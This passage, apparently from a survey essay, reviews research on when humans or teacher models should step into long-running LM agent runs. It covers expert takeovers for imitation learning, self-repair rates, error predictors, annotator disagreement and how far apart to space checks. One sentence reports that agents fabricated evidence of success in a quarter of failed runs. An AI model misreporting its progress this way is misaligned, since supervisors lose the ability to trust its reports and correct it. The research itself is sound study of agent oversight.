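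In *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, a study from the data company Scale AI, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) first checked whether covariate shift occurs in such agents. They ran two cloned students and their teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 50 times each on ten problems. They used another model to convert the history at every turn into a list of numbers, then measured how far the students' histories were from the teacher's. The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then kept growing. Random subsets of the teacher's own runs stayed close together. The students' situations were increasingly unlike the training data, though distance alone doesn't show that they were worse.

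Lauffer and colleagues propose a method with one takeover per run. The student starts the task, and at a random turn between 0 and 30 the teacher takes control and finishes it. An alternative is to choose the turn by the student's uncertainty. Software rewrites the history in the teacher's format, and the teacher isn't told that another model wrote the first part. In one example, the student spent 29 turns looking for a bug without finding it. The teacher then found it, wrote a patch and tested it. The developers keep only runs that pass the tests and mask the student's steps.

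This differs from DAgger because the teacher doesn't label the student's own turns. The teacher's first action after the takeover responds to a situation the student produced. After ten more turns, the situation is mostly the teacher's work, although the student's failed search is still in the history. The advantage is that the run reaches an end that can be scored with a test.

The method brought relative gains over cloning of 14% for a 7-billion-parameter student and 13% for a 32-billion-parameter one. The larger student had already trained on 2,000 of Claude's runs, and the table shows its results after further training. A "mixed run" is one that the student began and Claude finished.

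| Training data for the 32B student | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No further training | 31.2% |
| 3,000 full teacher runs | 36.0% |
| 961 mixed runs and 961 full teacher runs | 39.0% |
| 961 mixed runs and 2,000 full teacher runs | 40.0% |
| Mixed and full runs, student's steps not masked | 31.8% |
| Mixed and full runs, no filter for repetition | 36.4% |

The fairest comparison is between the scores of 36% and 40%, because their training sets are almost the same size. The difference is 20 tasks out of 500. Each score has a random error of about 2 points, so the gain is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

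In early experiments, combining mixed and full runs worked better than using either kind alone, which fits the cliff example. A likely reason is that the masked runs teach little about how to begin a task, because the student performed the opening steps in most of them and the new model doesn't learn from those steps.

Without masking, the larger student lost almost all of the benefit. The smaller one scored 17% with or without masking on SWE-bench Lite, a related benchmark where the study's models solved fewer tasks than on SWE-bench Verified. Training only on the student's own successful runs also hurt the larger student and made little difference to the smaller one. A student's steps therefore aren't necessarily worth copying just because the run passed its tests, and the steps before a human takeover need at least as much caution. Apollo's developers also mask the agent's faulty steps.

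The repetition filter removes runs in which the agent took the same action three times in a row or read files at least 20 times in a row. In the experiments with the larger student, it removed only 45 runs (3.6%), all of which had passed the tests, but leaving them in lowered the score by 3.6 points. Without the filter, the smaller student's score fell from 17% to 11%, below the 13.3% it had before the extra training.

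Lauffer and colleagues also grouped the mixed runs by the turn at which Claude took over, and trained a separate model for each group on 372 of its runs and 372 full teacher runs. Takeovers at turns 0–6, 7–15 and 16–30 led to scores of 31%, 32.4% and 32.6%. The researchers conclude that later switching helps more, but the first two scores differ by seven tasks and the last two by one, which is within the range of chance. None is far above the 31.2% scored before the training, so the training sets were probably too small to show whether later switching helps.

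*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026), by Li and colleagues, stays closer to the original DAgger algorithm. The students were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was a Qwen3 coding model with 30 billion. At every turn, a random draw decided whether the student or the teacher acted, and the teacher supplied a label either way. Each of the five rounds covered 512 tasks. The researchers dropped runs that ended without a valid patch but didn't require the patch to pass the tests.

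| Method | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Cloning successful teacher runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger, with turns mixed | 27.3% | 29.8% |

On-policy distillation, in which the teacher grades the student's tokens, was the best of the standard methods. DAgger beat it by 3.9 and 3.6 points with the two students, or about 18 and 17 of the 466 tasks that Li and colleagues could run out of 500. Cloning used only 684 runs, so its score isn't fairly comparable with DAgger's after five rounds. When the two methods had equal amounts of training data, the smaller student solved 26% of a 100-task subset with DAgger, while with cloning it peaked at 20% and then fell to 19%.

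Cloning alone raised the share of tasks on which the smaller student submitted a patch from 52.1% to 97.6%, and DAgger barely raised it further. But DAgger did improve the patches, as fewer of the failed ones contained errors that stopped the code from running.

However, the students had little freedom to go wrong. The teacher took 100% of turns in the first round, 80% in the second and 60% from the third onwards. In DAgger's theory, this share falls towards zero. At 60%, the student has about a 1% chance of taking all of any given five consecutive turns. The experiment therefore shows the value of correcting errors within a few turns, not after more than a day, which is how long the agent in the 30-hour run worked from a wrong assumption.

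Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Step-Level On-Policy Distillation*, object to any takeover because it changes the trajectory the student would otherwise have produced. In their method, the student finishes the run undisturbed, and the teacher then writes the action it would have taken at each of the student's steps. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, a student with 3 billion parameters solved 84.3% of tasks in familiar settings, compared with 32.1% after cloning and 85.7% for the teacher. The cloning score comes from an earlier paper, so differences in set-up may explain part of the gap, but hardly most of it.

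These ALFWorld runs last at most 30 turns. In a run of several days, leaving the student undisturbed causes a problem that doesn't arise in ALFWorld. After the template error at hour 2, the remaining 28 hours of computing would produce only situations in which the model is already broken, and the teacher would label all of them. A takeover at hour 3 would interrupt the student's natural trajectory but let the run reach situations worth learning from.

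### Replacing the teacher model with a person

The argument about unfamiliar situations applies whoever supplies the corrections, and the kart experiment shows that a person can supply them. The rules for handling the records should also apply to human corrections, since an unmasked mistake or a repetitive stretch is the same in the training data whoever fixed the problem afterwards. But neither software study used people to make corrections, and Lauffer and colleagues mention human experts only as a possible extension.

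The most obvious obstacle is the amount of labelling. Li and colleagues collected up to 2,560 runs, and their students typically stopped within about 40 turns. If every run had 40 turns, the teacher would have supplied about 102,000 labels. At one minute per label, a person would work for 1,700 hours and cost about $170,000 at the illustrative wage of $100 an hour. The single takeover is much more affordable. Finishing 961 half-done repairs at 20 minutes each would take 320 hours and cost $32,000, before counting the repairs that fail the tests.

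People wouldn't take over at random turns either. A random takeover often interrupts a run that is going well, which does little harm when the supervisor is a model. A person steps in when something looks wrong, so her corrections mostly address visible problems, and long stretches of the agent's work get no label. Each correction may be more informative as a result, but the studies didn't test this. Labelling afterwards, as in the method of Sun and colleagues, would cover every step, though Li and Zhang note that labels people add in retrospect can be inconsistent.

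A correction can also depend on knowledge outside the agent's history. The engineer may type in the right template because she remembers it from an earlier project. The model then can't represent her policy, which breaks a condition of both the DAgger guarantee and the theorem in favour of cloning. She can partly fix this by opening the table of supported models before she makes the change, so that the record includes the evidence for the correction.

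## Telling a real drift from an error the agent will repair

An error is a reason to intervene only if the run will go better with help than without it. If V is the average final score from a given history, an intervention is worth V afterwards minus what V would have been had the supervisor left the agent alone. Correcting the wrong file path in the 30-hour run would have gained almost nothing and kept an example of self-recovery out of the record, whereas fixing the template promptly was worth about 40 points. Only the wrong path produced an error message, so the engineer can't rely on error messages alone to decide when to intervene.

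### How often agents repair their own errors

*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia et al., 2026) counts how often agents recovered from errors on their own, using existing recordings of agents that worked without help. Its dataset, ReInBench, contains 1,259 runs with 1,403 errors. Most of the runs are desktop tasks, such as editing a spreadsheet or moving information between applications, and the rest are website tasks.

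For each error, the researchers recorded the step where it began, the step where the agent visibly noticed it, if it did, and the step where the screen or page showed that the problem was gone. In one flight search, the agent selected the browser's address bar instead of the departure field at step 3 and typed "SEA" into it at step 4. It noticed at step 5 and reopened the airline's site at step 8 to resume the search. Two language models first labelled every run independently. Three researchers then checked each label, and where the models disagreed, the researchers reread the whole run and settled the labels together. They could see the models' labels while checking, so their judgements weren't fully independent.

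The agents repaired 54.8% of errors on the desktop tasks and 32.8% on the web tasks. The last column below is calculated from the counts of runs and errors.

| Agent's model | Tasks | Runs | Errors | Share repaired | Unrepaired errors per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Desktop | 304 | 588 | 45.6% | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Desktop | 339 | 343 | 65.9% | 0.35 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Desktop | 343 | 271 | 60.9% | 0.31 |
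| GPT-5 | Web | 273 | 201 | 32.8% | 0.49 |

Kimi repaired a smaller share of its errors than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but made fewer errors, so it left slightly fewer problems for a supervisor. The three desktop agents ranked in the same order by share repaired when compared only on tasks where all three made errors (43.8%, 64.4% and 52.7%). The gap between desktop and web tasks is harder to interpret because the web agent used a different model and its logs had no screenshots to confirm a repair.

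The median repair took two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, though the slowest took 78 and 48. A short wait therefore helps a supervisor tell a lasting error from one the agent will repair. Of 100 desktop errors, about 45 are never repaired, and at least half of the other 55 are repaired within two steps. An error still open after two steps has about a 62% chance of staying unrepaired, up from 45% at the start. But two steps on a desktop task are two clicks or keystrokes, whereas one step of the 30-hour run can be a training job that lasts half a day. A supervisor of such a run should measure the wait in hours and processor time.

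She also can't rely on the agent to acknowledge a mistake, because in 172 of the 725 repairs it showed no sign of noticing the error. For example, an agent might switch back and forth between two product pages without learning anything new, then choose the right product and move on.

Letting an agent repair an error may also help it later in the same run. After one repair, agents fixed 76.0% of later errors of the same type but only 47.5% of those of a different type. Duan and colleagues suggest that the agent reuses what worked before. Alternatively, some types of error may be easy to repair every time they occur.

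Repairing only some of the errors was no better than repairing none. Among the 727 runs with errors for which they analysed completion, Duan and colleagues found these completion rates:

| Errors the agent repaired | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| All | 60.0% |
| Some | 18.0% |
| None | 20.6% |

One remaining error is often enough to make a task fail, which would explain the low figure for partial repair. But runs with partial repair contain at least two errors by definition, so their tasks may also have been harder. Easy tasks probably raise both the repair rate and the completion rate, so we can't use the table to estimate how many more tasks the agents would have completed if someone had fixed the remaining errors.

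Duan and colleagues didn't intervene in any runs, so their data can't show whether help would have rescued the failed runs or disturbed the successful ones. Their tasks are also short. An agent that clicks on the wrong field can usually see the result on the next screen, while the agent with the wrong template saw nothing unusual for 12 hours. Repair rates could therefore be much lower for long research runs.

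### Predicting which errors will stay

Duan and colleagues also built a predictor, ReCoF, which estimates when an error occurs whether the agent will repair it. It uses the task and up to five recent steps, including the agent's reasoning and any screenshots. Several classifiers, trained on past errors and their outcomes, each produce a score. A language model also uses the recent steps to predict, yes or no, whether the agent will repair the error. A formula combines the scores with this answer, which changes the weight of each score.

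In the results below, an alarm is a prediction that an error will stay unrepaired. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of unrepaired errors that raise an alarm.

| Agent's model | ReCoF precision | ReCoF recall | Precision of the language model alone | Recall of the language model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69.6% | 74.7% | 69.8% | 56.6% |
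| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.2% | 64.4% | 72.2% | 56.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 71.1% | 58.9% | 50.0% | 44.4% |

Suppose Claude Sonnet 4.5 makes 100 errors and will leave 34 unrepaired. With a recall of 64.4%, ReCoF raises an alarm for 22 of the 34 and misses 12. With a precision of 72.2%, it raises about 30 alarms in total, 8 of them false. If each alarm takes a supervisor 6 minutes, she spends 3 hours on them. Responding to all 100 errors would take her 10 hours, and 66 of her responses would be unnecessary.

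Whether that saving is worthwhile depends on how much a miss costs. At $100 an hour, a false alarm costs $10 of her time. A missed drift point in the 30-hour run can waste $480 of computing, as much as 48 false alarms. Developers of long runs should therefore set the predictor to raise alarms more readily, accepting lower precision for higher recall, as long as a false alarm wastes only time.

These figures are optimistic for live use, because Duan and colleagues told the predictor which step each error occurred in. In a live run, a person or program first has to find the error, and some of the steps they flag won't contain one. The test was also small, with 238 errors across the three agents.

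### When stepping in does harm

False alarms can do more harm than wasting time. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, the critic, to predict from the steps so far whether a run would fail. Given one step from a failing run and one from a successful run, the critic rated the step from the failing run as riskier about 94% of the time. When the predicted chance of failure was above 60%, the software either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning that the run was likely to fail.

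On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, undoing actions cut the success rate of an agent based on MiniMax-M2.1 from 64% to 38%. With the same treatment, an agent based on GLM-4.7 stayed at 70.3%. The critic was somewhat less accurate for MiniMax, but Vasudev and colleagues attribute most of the damage to how badly that agent coped with interruptions. They calculate the change in the success rate as

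p × r − (1 − p) × d

where p is the share of tasks the agent fails unaided, r is the share of those failures that intervention rescues, and d is the share of successes that it spoils. In a pilot on the household tasks of ALFWorld, an agent based on Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of tasks, and the interventions rescued 12% of the failures and spoiled 56% of the successes. The formula gives 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, a gain of about 4.5 percentage points. If the agent had failed only half of its tasks, the same r and d would have meant a loss of 22 points. Across the full set of 202 tasks, the best result they report as statistically significant was a gain of 2.8 points.

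These interventions warned the agent but did not correct it. An engineer who replaces the wrong template with the right one should rescue far more runs than a bare warning does, and spoil fewer. She can still spoil a run, for instance by stopping an unusual approach that would have worked, so the formula applies to her too, with different values of r and d.

Comparing separate attempts at the same task also makes r and d hard to measure. If an agent's choices vary between attempts, some failures will become successes, and vice versa, without any intervention. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by splitting each run at a chosen point. Both continuations started from the same state and history, and the model always chose its most probable output. Only one continuation included the intervention, so any difference in the result was due to it.

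In their experiment, which also used ALFWorld, the researchers showed the agent an outdated or empty description of its surroundings. The intervention was an extra "look" command that returned the current description. They used the paired results to train a program that intervenes only if it predicts that the description is faulty, that the run will otherwise fail, and that looking again will help. In 300 test runs on 75 tasks, the success rate rose from 70.33% to 73.33%, a net gain of nine runs. The program never interrupted a run in which the description was correct. A similar test of human corrections would show directly which ones were necessary, but continuing a 30-hour run both with and without each correction could almost double the computing bill.

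### How long a decisive error stays hidden

The best moment to intervene often comes before anything looks wrong. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,794 runs of seven models, each in three agent programs, on 89 command-line tasks. In the 1,184 failed runs, annotators marked three points: the error that decided the outcome, the lock-in (after which the agent never got back on course), and the first visible sign of failure.

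| Event in a failed run | Median step |
|---|---|
| Decisive error | 7 |
| Lock-in | about 12 |
| First visible sign | about 16 |
| End of the run | 27 |

In one run, an agent tried to move into a project's folder at step 2. The command failed but printed nothing, so the agent assumed it had worked. By step 6 the agent was committed to building a website in the wrong folder. The first error message appeared at step 23, when the agent tried to save its work to the project. A supervisor who checked at step 15 would have seen the agent writing web pages without any apparent trouble.

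The median gap between the decisive error and lock-in was one step, although the medians in the table are five steps apart. In 39% of failed runs there was no gap, while 239 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps. But lock-in describes what the agent did afterwards, and a person may still be able to rescue a run that the agent won't. The agent with the wrong template never returned to the cause, so by this definition the run may have locked in at hour 2. An engineer could have fixed it at hour 3, or at hour 14 with 16 hours left to train again.

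Of the successful runs, 71% had recovered from at least one error. Successful and failed runs produced visible error signals about equally often (74% and 72%), but the agent responded to at least one signal in 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed runs before lock-in. Successful repairs took a median of 5 steps, and failed attempts took 12. An ignored warning or a long repair is therefore a better reason for a supervisor to step in than an error message alone.

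An agent can be off course even while it is repairing something. In 24% of failed runs, the agent spent most of its remaining steps fixing the wrong problem, for a median of 21 steps. The agent in the 30-hour run spent six hours on better training examples, which would also count as fixing the wrong problem. An agent's own progress reports can't reliably show whether it is off course, because agents fabricated evidence of success in 26% of failed runs, mostly at or after lock-in.

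Zhao and colleagues also tested whether a model could recognise lock-in as it happened. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given the beginning of a run without the outcome. Its reports of lock-in were correct 82% of the time, but it flagged fewer than one failure in ten before lock-in. It found only 18.2% of the locked-in runs when given just the task's name, and 28.8% when also given the main requirements. The improvement suggests that a human supervisor should keep the task's requirements beside the log, since an agent can work smoothly while ignoring one of them.

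The log often contains evidence of an error before the run fails. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 95 failed multi-agent runs, mostly on research questions. The fault that led to failure typically occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 68 runs, something in the log contradicted the mistaken belief or action before the failure, but an agent acted on that evidence in only seven of them. A supervisor could catch such errors without knowing the solution, by comparing the agent's assumptions with the outputs it has already received. This check wouldn't have exposed the template error at hour 2, because the agent had never opened the table that contradicted its choice.

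Wang and colleagues used a language model for all the labelling, and they haven't measured its agreement with people on the same questions. They did compare the starting points it chose with the decisive steps that human annotators had marked in 88 of the runs. The two were within one step in 59% of those runs, and the model's choice was earlier in 37 of them, often because the mistaken assumption was already in the agents' plan.

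### Whether people agree on the moment

If people can't agree on when to step in, it is unclear what an automatic trigger should imitate. Even after a run had failed, the annotators in the LongRCA study often disagreed about which error was decisive. Modgil (2026), in *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, asked three people where they would have interrupted a coding agent during a 56-action run. They could mark each action as a point where the agent should pause, reflect on other approaches or clarify something it didn't understand.

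The annotators were told to treat intervention as the exception, but one marked 53 of the 56 actions as needing clarification. Modgil discarded these labels and asked the annotator to start again with a clearer brief. In the final labels, the three annotators marked 8, 6 and 15 actions. No action was marked by all three, and only six were marked by two.

Simple percentages hide how weak this agreement is. The two people who agreed most gave the same answer for 48 of the 56 actions, or 86%, counting the actions that both left unmarked. But both marked so few that they would have agreed on about 78% by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the annotators achieved:

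(0.857 − 0.781) / (1 − 0.781) ≈ 0.35

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. The other two pairs scored 0.09 and −0.18. Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure, was 0.047 for all three annotators together, below the 0.667 usually required for even tentative conclusions. The annotators also agreed poorly on the type of intervention, with an alpha of 0.226 for "reflect" and below zero for "clarify".

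One run and three annotators are too few to show how much supervisors disagree in general. The agent also eventually fixed the bug without help, so the run may not have contained a drift point, and people might agree more about a run that was really failing. Zhao and colleagues' annotators did agree closely on the timing of events, with kappa scores of at least 0.94. Unlike a live supervisor, however, they knew the runs had failed and worked from answers a model had already drafted.

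Modgil also tried four kinds of automatic trigger, and none reproduced the human labels well. One kind calculated the emotions a human developer might feel in the agent's place and called for an intervention when, for example, "frustration" passed a threshold. In five runs, these triggers fired on 39% to 83% of all actions because of faults in the software. It had no rule that could lower frustration, and a timing fault kept frustration from fading, so it could only rise. The high rates are therefore not evidence about the agents. Modgil had first attributed them to the agents' failure to recover from difficulty, but withdrew that explanation in a later correction to the paper.

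Language models that judged each action did little better. The smallest, gpt-5.4-mini, never called for an intervention. The best F1 score among the larger models, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.22 in the main test. When Modgil repeated one test of Claude with identical settings, the number of actions Claude marked for reflection rose from 6 to 13. The F1 scores measure agreement with one annotator, and the other two often disagreed with that annotator's choices, so even a perfect trigger might have scored badly.

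Because of the disagreement, two supervisors guiding the same agent may produce quite different records. A rule based on something visible, such as stepping in when a repair has taken more than five steps, would probably give more consistent data than an instruction to step in when the run looks problematic. But it would miss silent errors like the wrong template.

### When users of web agents step in

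In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded what people do when nobody tells them when to intervene. Twenty participants each completed 20 tasks with an agent in their web browser. The researchers set half of the tasks, and the participants chose the rest. The agent highlighted each action before taking it, and the participant could let it continue, pause it or take over. The tasks were short, averaging seven to nine steps and less than two minutes.

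People stepped in when the agent chose the wrong element, acted too early or got stuck in a loop, but also when it hadn't made a mistake. Some realised they wanted a particular brand of toothpaste only after seeing the agent choose one. Others took over in advance because a page had a difficult menu or an earlier attempt had gone wrong.

Guo and colleagues sorted the participants into four groups by how often and when they intervened, how many steps they took, and whether they gave control back.

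| Style | When they stepped in | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Hands-off | Rarely | The agent did most tasks alone |
| Takeover | Rarely, usually late | They tended to finish the task themselves |
| Hands-on | Often, fairly late | Control passed back and forth |
| Collaborative | Selectively, and earlier | They consistently gave control back |

The boundaries between the styles are rough, because the study had only 20 people and the researchers fixed the number of groups in advance. The styles would still matter for training data, because they leave different records. A supervisor who takes over and finishes the task leaves a demonstration of the ending, while one who makes a short correction and hands back control leaves both the correction and a record of how the agent continues from it.

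The researchers then trained models to predict, before each action, whether the participant would intervene. The test had 251 steps with 37 interventions and left out the hands-off group. The best model by the researchers' own timing score, a fine-tuned version of Gemma 27B, predicted 8 of the 37 interventions (21.6% recall) and raised 8 false alarms (50% precision). It was right on 85.3% of all steps, the same accuracy as a program that never predicts an intervention. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given two examples and time to reason, predicted 21 of the interventions but raised 74 false alarms.

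Even these modest predictions may make an agent more pleasant to use. Guo and colleagues built a version that asked for input only when the model expected an intervention, and 16 people rated it 36.8% higher on average than the original participants had rated the earlier agent. Twelve of the 16 had never used the earlier agent, so the comparison is mostly between different people. The higher ratings also don't show that the agent asked at the points where a run would otherwise have failed. The model learned from every kind of intervention, including one where a person changed their mind about toothpaste rather than correcting an error.

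## How often a supervisor should step in

A supervisor can catch a drift point only if she checks the run, and each check takes time. If the engineer in the 30-hour example first checks at hour 14, the agent has already spent 12 hours and $192 of GPU time on the wrong template. The developers also lose training data, because they have to mask or discard much of what the agent did in those hours, and the record contains nothing about improving a working model.

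Stepping in too often increases the supervisor's wages and also changes what the training data contains. Agents repaired about 55% of their errors on the desktop tasks that Duan and colleagues studied, and a supervisor who corrected every error immediately would replace those examples of self-recovery with her own actions. The agent would also practise only in runs where help soon arrives, although it will have no help after deployment.

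### Spacing the checks

A simple calculation shows how these costs pull against each other. It is an illustration with invented prices. Suppose that a check costs c dollars, that the agent drifts d times an hour, and that each hour off course wastes L dollars. If the engineer checks every I hours, the checks cost c/I dollars an hour. A drift is equally likely to begin at any moment between two checks, so it lasts I/2 hours on average before she finds it, and drifts waste dLI/2 dollars an hour. Together:

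cost per hour = c/I + dLI/2

A longer interval lowers the cost of checking and raises the cost of drifting. The sum is lowest where its derivative, −c/I² + dL/2, equals zero:

I = √(2c / (dL))

Suppose a check costs $5 (three minutes of the supervisor's time at $100 an hour) and each hour the agent spends off course costs $20 ($16 for the eight GPUs and $4 for model fees).

| Phase of the run | Drifts | Best interval | Cost of checks per hour | Cost of drifting per hour |
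|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing scripts | 2 an hour | 30 minutes | $10 | $10 |
| Training a model | 1 in 50 hours | 5 hours | $1 | $1 |

The drift rate differs by a factor of 100 between the phases, but the interval differs only by a factor of 10 because it depends on the square root of the drift rate. The engineer doesn't need precise estimates. If she thinks the agent drifts four times as often as it does, she will check twice as often as she should, which raises the total cost by only 25%.

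The engineer can check less often when the agent repairs some of its own errors, because d should include only the errors that the agent won't repair. If the agent quickly repairs a share r of its errors, the best interval between checks grows by a factor of 1/√(1 − r). With two errors an hour and no repairs, the engineer should check every 30 minutes. The interval rises to 45 minutes if the agent repairs 55% of the errors, as on the desktop tasks, and to about 95 minutes if it repairs 90%.

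The formula assumes that drifts occur at random and at a steady rate, that every check reveals any drift, and that a late correction takes no more work than an early one. It also counts some wasted hours twice, because an agent that is already off course can drift again without wasting more money. The double counting matters little when drifts are rare. With two drifts an hour, counting each wasted hour once moves the best interval from 30 to about 50 minutes, although checking every 30 minutes would cost only 7% more. On either schedule, the agent spends over a third of its time off course, so improving the agent or adding automatic tests would probably help more than adjusting the schedule.

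Checks that sometimes miss a drift should be closer together. If the engineer notices a drift in only half of her checks, it lasts three times as long on average, and the interval from the formula falls from 30 minutes to about 17. If she can't recognise the error at all, extra checks raise the cost of supervision without catching it.

Evenly spaced checks also don't account for what the agent is about to do. A wrong template does little harm while the agent is still writing the configuration file, but it wastes 12 hours of computing once the training job has started. One check just before the job starts is therefore more useful than several during it. Apollo's example schedule at least separates scripting from training.

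### Stepping in where the teacher disagrees

An even schedule makes sense when the supervisor knows nothing about the run between checks. If some signal showed where the agent was in trouble, she could go there instead. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *UOPD*, tested such a signal in September 2026, with a stronger language model as the supervisor and no people involved. The signal is the teacher's confidence in what the student has just written:

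C = (1/n) × Σ log π_T(yⱼ | h, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁)

The student's output has n tokens, y₁ to yₙ, and π_T is the probability that the teacher would produce each one. A low C means the teacher would rarely have written this output in the same situation.

In a pilot on ALFWorld household tasks, a 3-billion-parameter student model worked alone for up to 50 turns. The researchers then replayed each run to a chosen turn, replaced the student's action with the teacher's, and let the student continue. In one version, they chose the first turn at which the teacher's confidence fell into the lowest quarter of all recorded values, excluding the opening and final turns. In the other, they chose a turn at random. Neither model received any training in between.

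| Help from the teacher | Tasks completed | Runs that went back to an earlier state |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 of 93 (14%) | 94% |
| One action at a random turn | 15 of 93 (16%) | 91% |
| One action at a low-confidence turn | 24 of 93 (26%) | 81% |

One action at the right moment nearly doubled the success rate. However, the two kinds of help differ by only nine tasks, and some of that advantage may come from helping early. The first low-confidence turn probably came early in most runs, whereas a random turn falls halfway through on average and leaves the student less time to benefit.

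The training experiments don't have this problem, because the random takeovers could occur at any turn and followed the same schedule as the targeted ones. The software used recent confidence scores to set its threshold so that the teacher took about 30% of turns at first and 5% later. When the teacher took over, the student learned to copy the teacher's action. On all other turns, the student acted and the teacher graded its tokens, as in ordinary on-policy distillation. The researchers then tested the student without help on household tasks and on WebShop, a simulated online shop.

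| Turns the teacher took during training | Household tasks, familiar settings | Household tasks, new settings | Shopping tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 85.3% | 66.9% |
| 30% falling to 5%, at random | 88.3% | 83.8% | 64.6% |
| 30% falling to 5%, low confidence | 90.0% | 88.8% | 69.3% |
| 15% throughout, low confidence | 90.0% | 89.6% | 67.7% |
| 50% falling to 30%, low confidence | 90.5% | 86.6% | 59.4% |

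Random takeovers were no better than none, so the benefit here seems to depend on where the teacher stepped in. With the heaviest takeover schedule, the student's completion rate on shopping tasks was 7.5 percentage points lower than that of a student trained without takeovers. One possible reason is that the teacher still took almost a third of the turns late in training, so the student had less practice at finishing a purchase alone.

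The right amount of help may depend on the student. A weaker student, with 1.5 billion parameters, completed 58.6% of shopping tasks after training with the heaviest schedule of takeovers, compared with 52.3% after training without them. The study didn't test this student on a lighter schedule, which might have worked even better. Each score is an average of three evaluations, which captures variation between tests but not between training runs. Each test had only 128 to 140 tasks, so differences of two or three points could be chance.

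Zhang and colleagues also separated the two effects of a takeover, which redirects the run and gives the student an action to copy. With both effects, the success rate on household tasks in new settings was 88.8%. It fell to 84.3% when the student trained on the teacher's actions but the run continued with the student's own, and to 80.8% when the teacher's actions redirected the run but the student didn't train on them. A human correction that saves a run may therefore lose much of its value if it never enters the training data, perhaps because the engineer made it outside the agent's tools.

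### Letting chance decide

Any fixed threshold treats nearly identical situations differently, because a small error in the signal can push a turn from one side to the other. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Teacher Intervention for Agentic On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2026 paper, make the decision partly random. For each token that the student writes, the software divides the teacher's probability by the student's to get a ratio r, and calculates

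g = r − 1 − log r

which is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. The average of g over the whole output is a disagreement score, s, and the teacher takes over with probability

s / (1 + s)

A score of 0.25 gives a 20% chance of a takeover, a score of 1 gives 50%, and a score of 4 gives 80%. The student sometimes keeps control even when the teacher strongly disagrees, and the teacher sometimes takes over when the two nearly agree.

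The table shows results for a student with 1.7 billion parameters and a teacher with 4 billion, both language models. The household column is a simple average of the published scores for six types of ALFWorld task. ScienceWorld is a text environment where the agent does elementary science experiments.

| When the teacher takes over | Household tasks | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 41.7% | 17.1% |
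| At random, with a preset chance that falls to zero | 54.0% | 16.2% |
| Whenever disagreement passes the best fixed threshold | 61.7% | 23.2% |
| At random, with a chance that rises with disagreement | 66.0% | 27.5% |

On the household tasks, takeovers that ignored the student's behaviour improved results by 12 points, whereas random takeovers in the UOPD experiments brought no gain. The UOPD students already completed over 85% of household tasks without takeovers, so they had little room to improve. The training methods also differ, so these results don't establish how much a supervisor achieves by stepping in without regard to what the student is doing.

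The comparison with fixed thresholds is cleaner because only the takeover rule changed. The random rule beat the best of three thresholds on every type of task. The preset chance belongs to an earlier method that also differs in how it learns from the teacher's tokens. More frequent help can't explain the advantage of the rule based on disagreement over that method, because it was still ahead when both used the same number of teacher interventions, by 62.7% to 50.7% on household tasks and by 24.2% to 13.1% on ScienceWorld.

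According to Liu and colleagues, randomness helps because it leaves the student some freedom and because the disagreement score is noisy. A human supervisor could likewise make some checks at random times and occasionally leave a suspicious step alone. Random checks might catch errors that set off no alarm, such as the wrong template. Leaving a step alone would show whether the agent can recover by itself, but she may not want to risk a 12-hour training job.

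These methods save much less human attention than the takeover rates suggest. The teacher has to evaluate every output before the software can decide whether to replace it, so a human teacher would have to watch continuously. A more practical arrangement would have a model score each output and call the engineer when the score is high. However, the scoring model must reveal its token probabilities, and Liu and colleagues note that many of the strongest models are available only through services that don't provide them.

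### Putting a price on help

How much an intervention adds to the score can be stated exactly. Let Q(h, a) be the average final score if the agent takes action a in situation h and then continues alone. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for any rule about when the teacher steps in,

J(assisted) − J(alone) = E[ Σ (Q(h, a_teacher) − Q(h, a_student)) ]

J is the average score, and the sum covers the turns where the teacher took over. Each takeover contributes the difference between the score the student would go on to achieve after the teacher's action and the score it would achieve after its own action. If a takeover carries a penalty of λ points, it is worthwhile when the expected difference is larger than λ.

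A model can learn to make this judgement if its reward includes the price. *ReHAC* was an early version of this for LLM agents, which Feng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model-based Human-Agent Collaboration for Complex Task Solving*, trained with the reward

R = T − λC

where T is the task score and C is the number of steps that a human performs. Before each step, a small language model decides whether the agent or the human should take it. With λ = 0.08, a human step has to raise the score by more than 8 points out of 100 to pay for itself. For comparison, if a developer values a usable trajectory at $1,000, a correction that costs $10 corresponds to λ = 0.01.

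One of the experiments used real people, fourteen graduate students who worked with a GPT-3.5-based agent on HotpotQA's multi-document questions. They produced about 2,000 trajectories in four days and were paid about $10 an hour. Each step was assigned at random to a student or the agent, so the data included both good and bad moments for help. The students could consult GPT-4's answers, so some of the "human" help came from a model.

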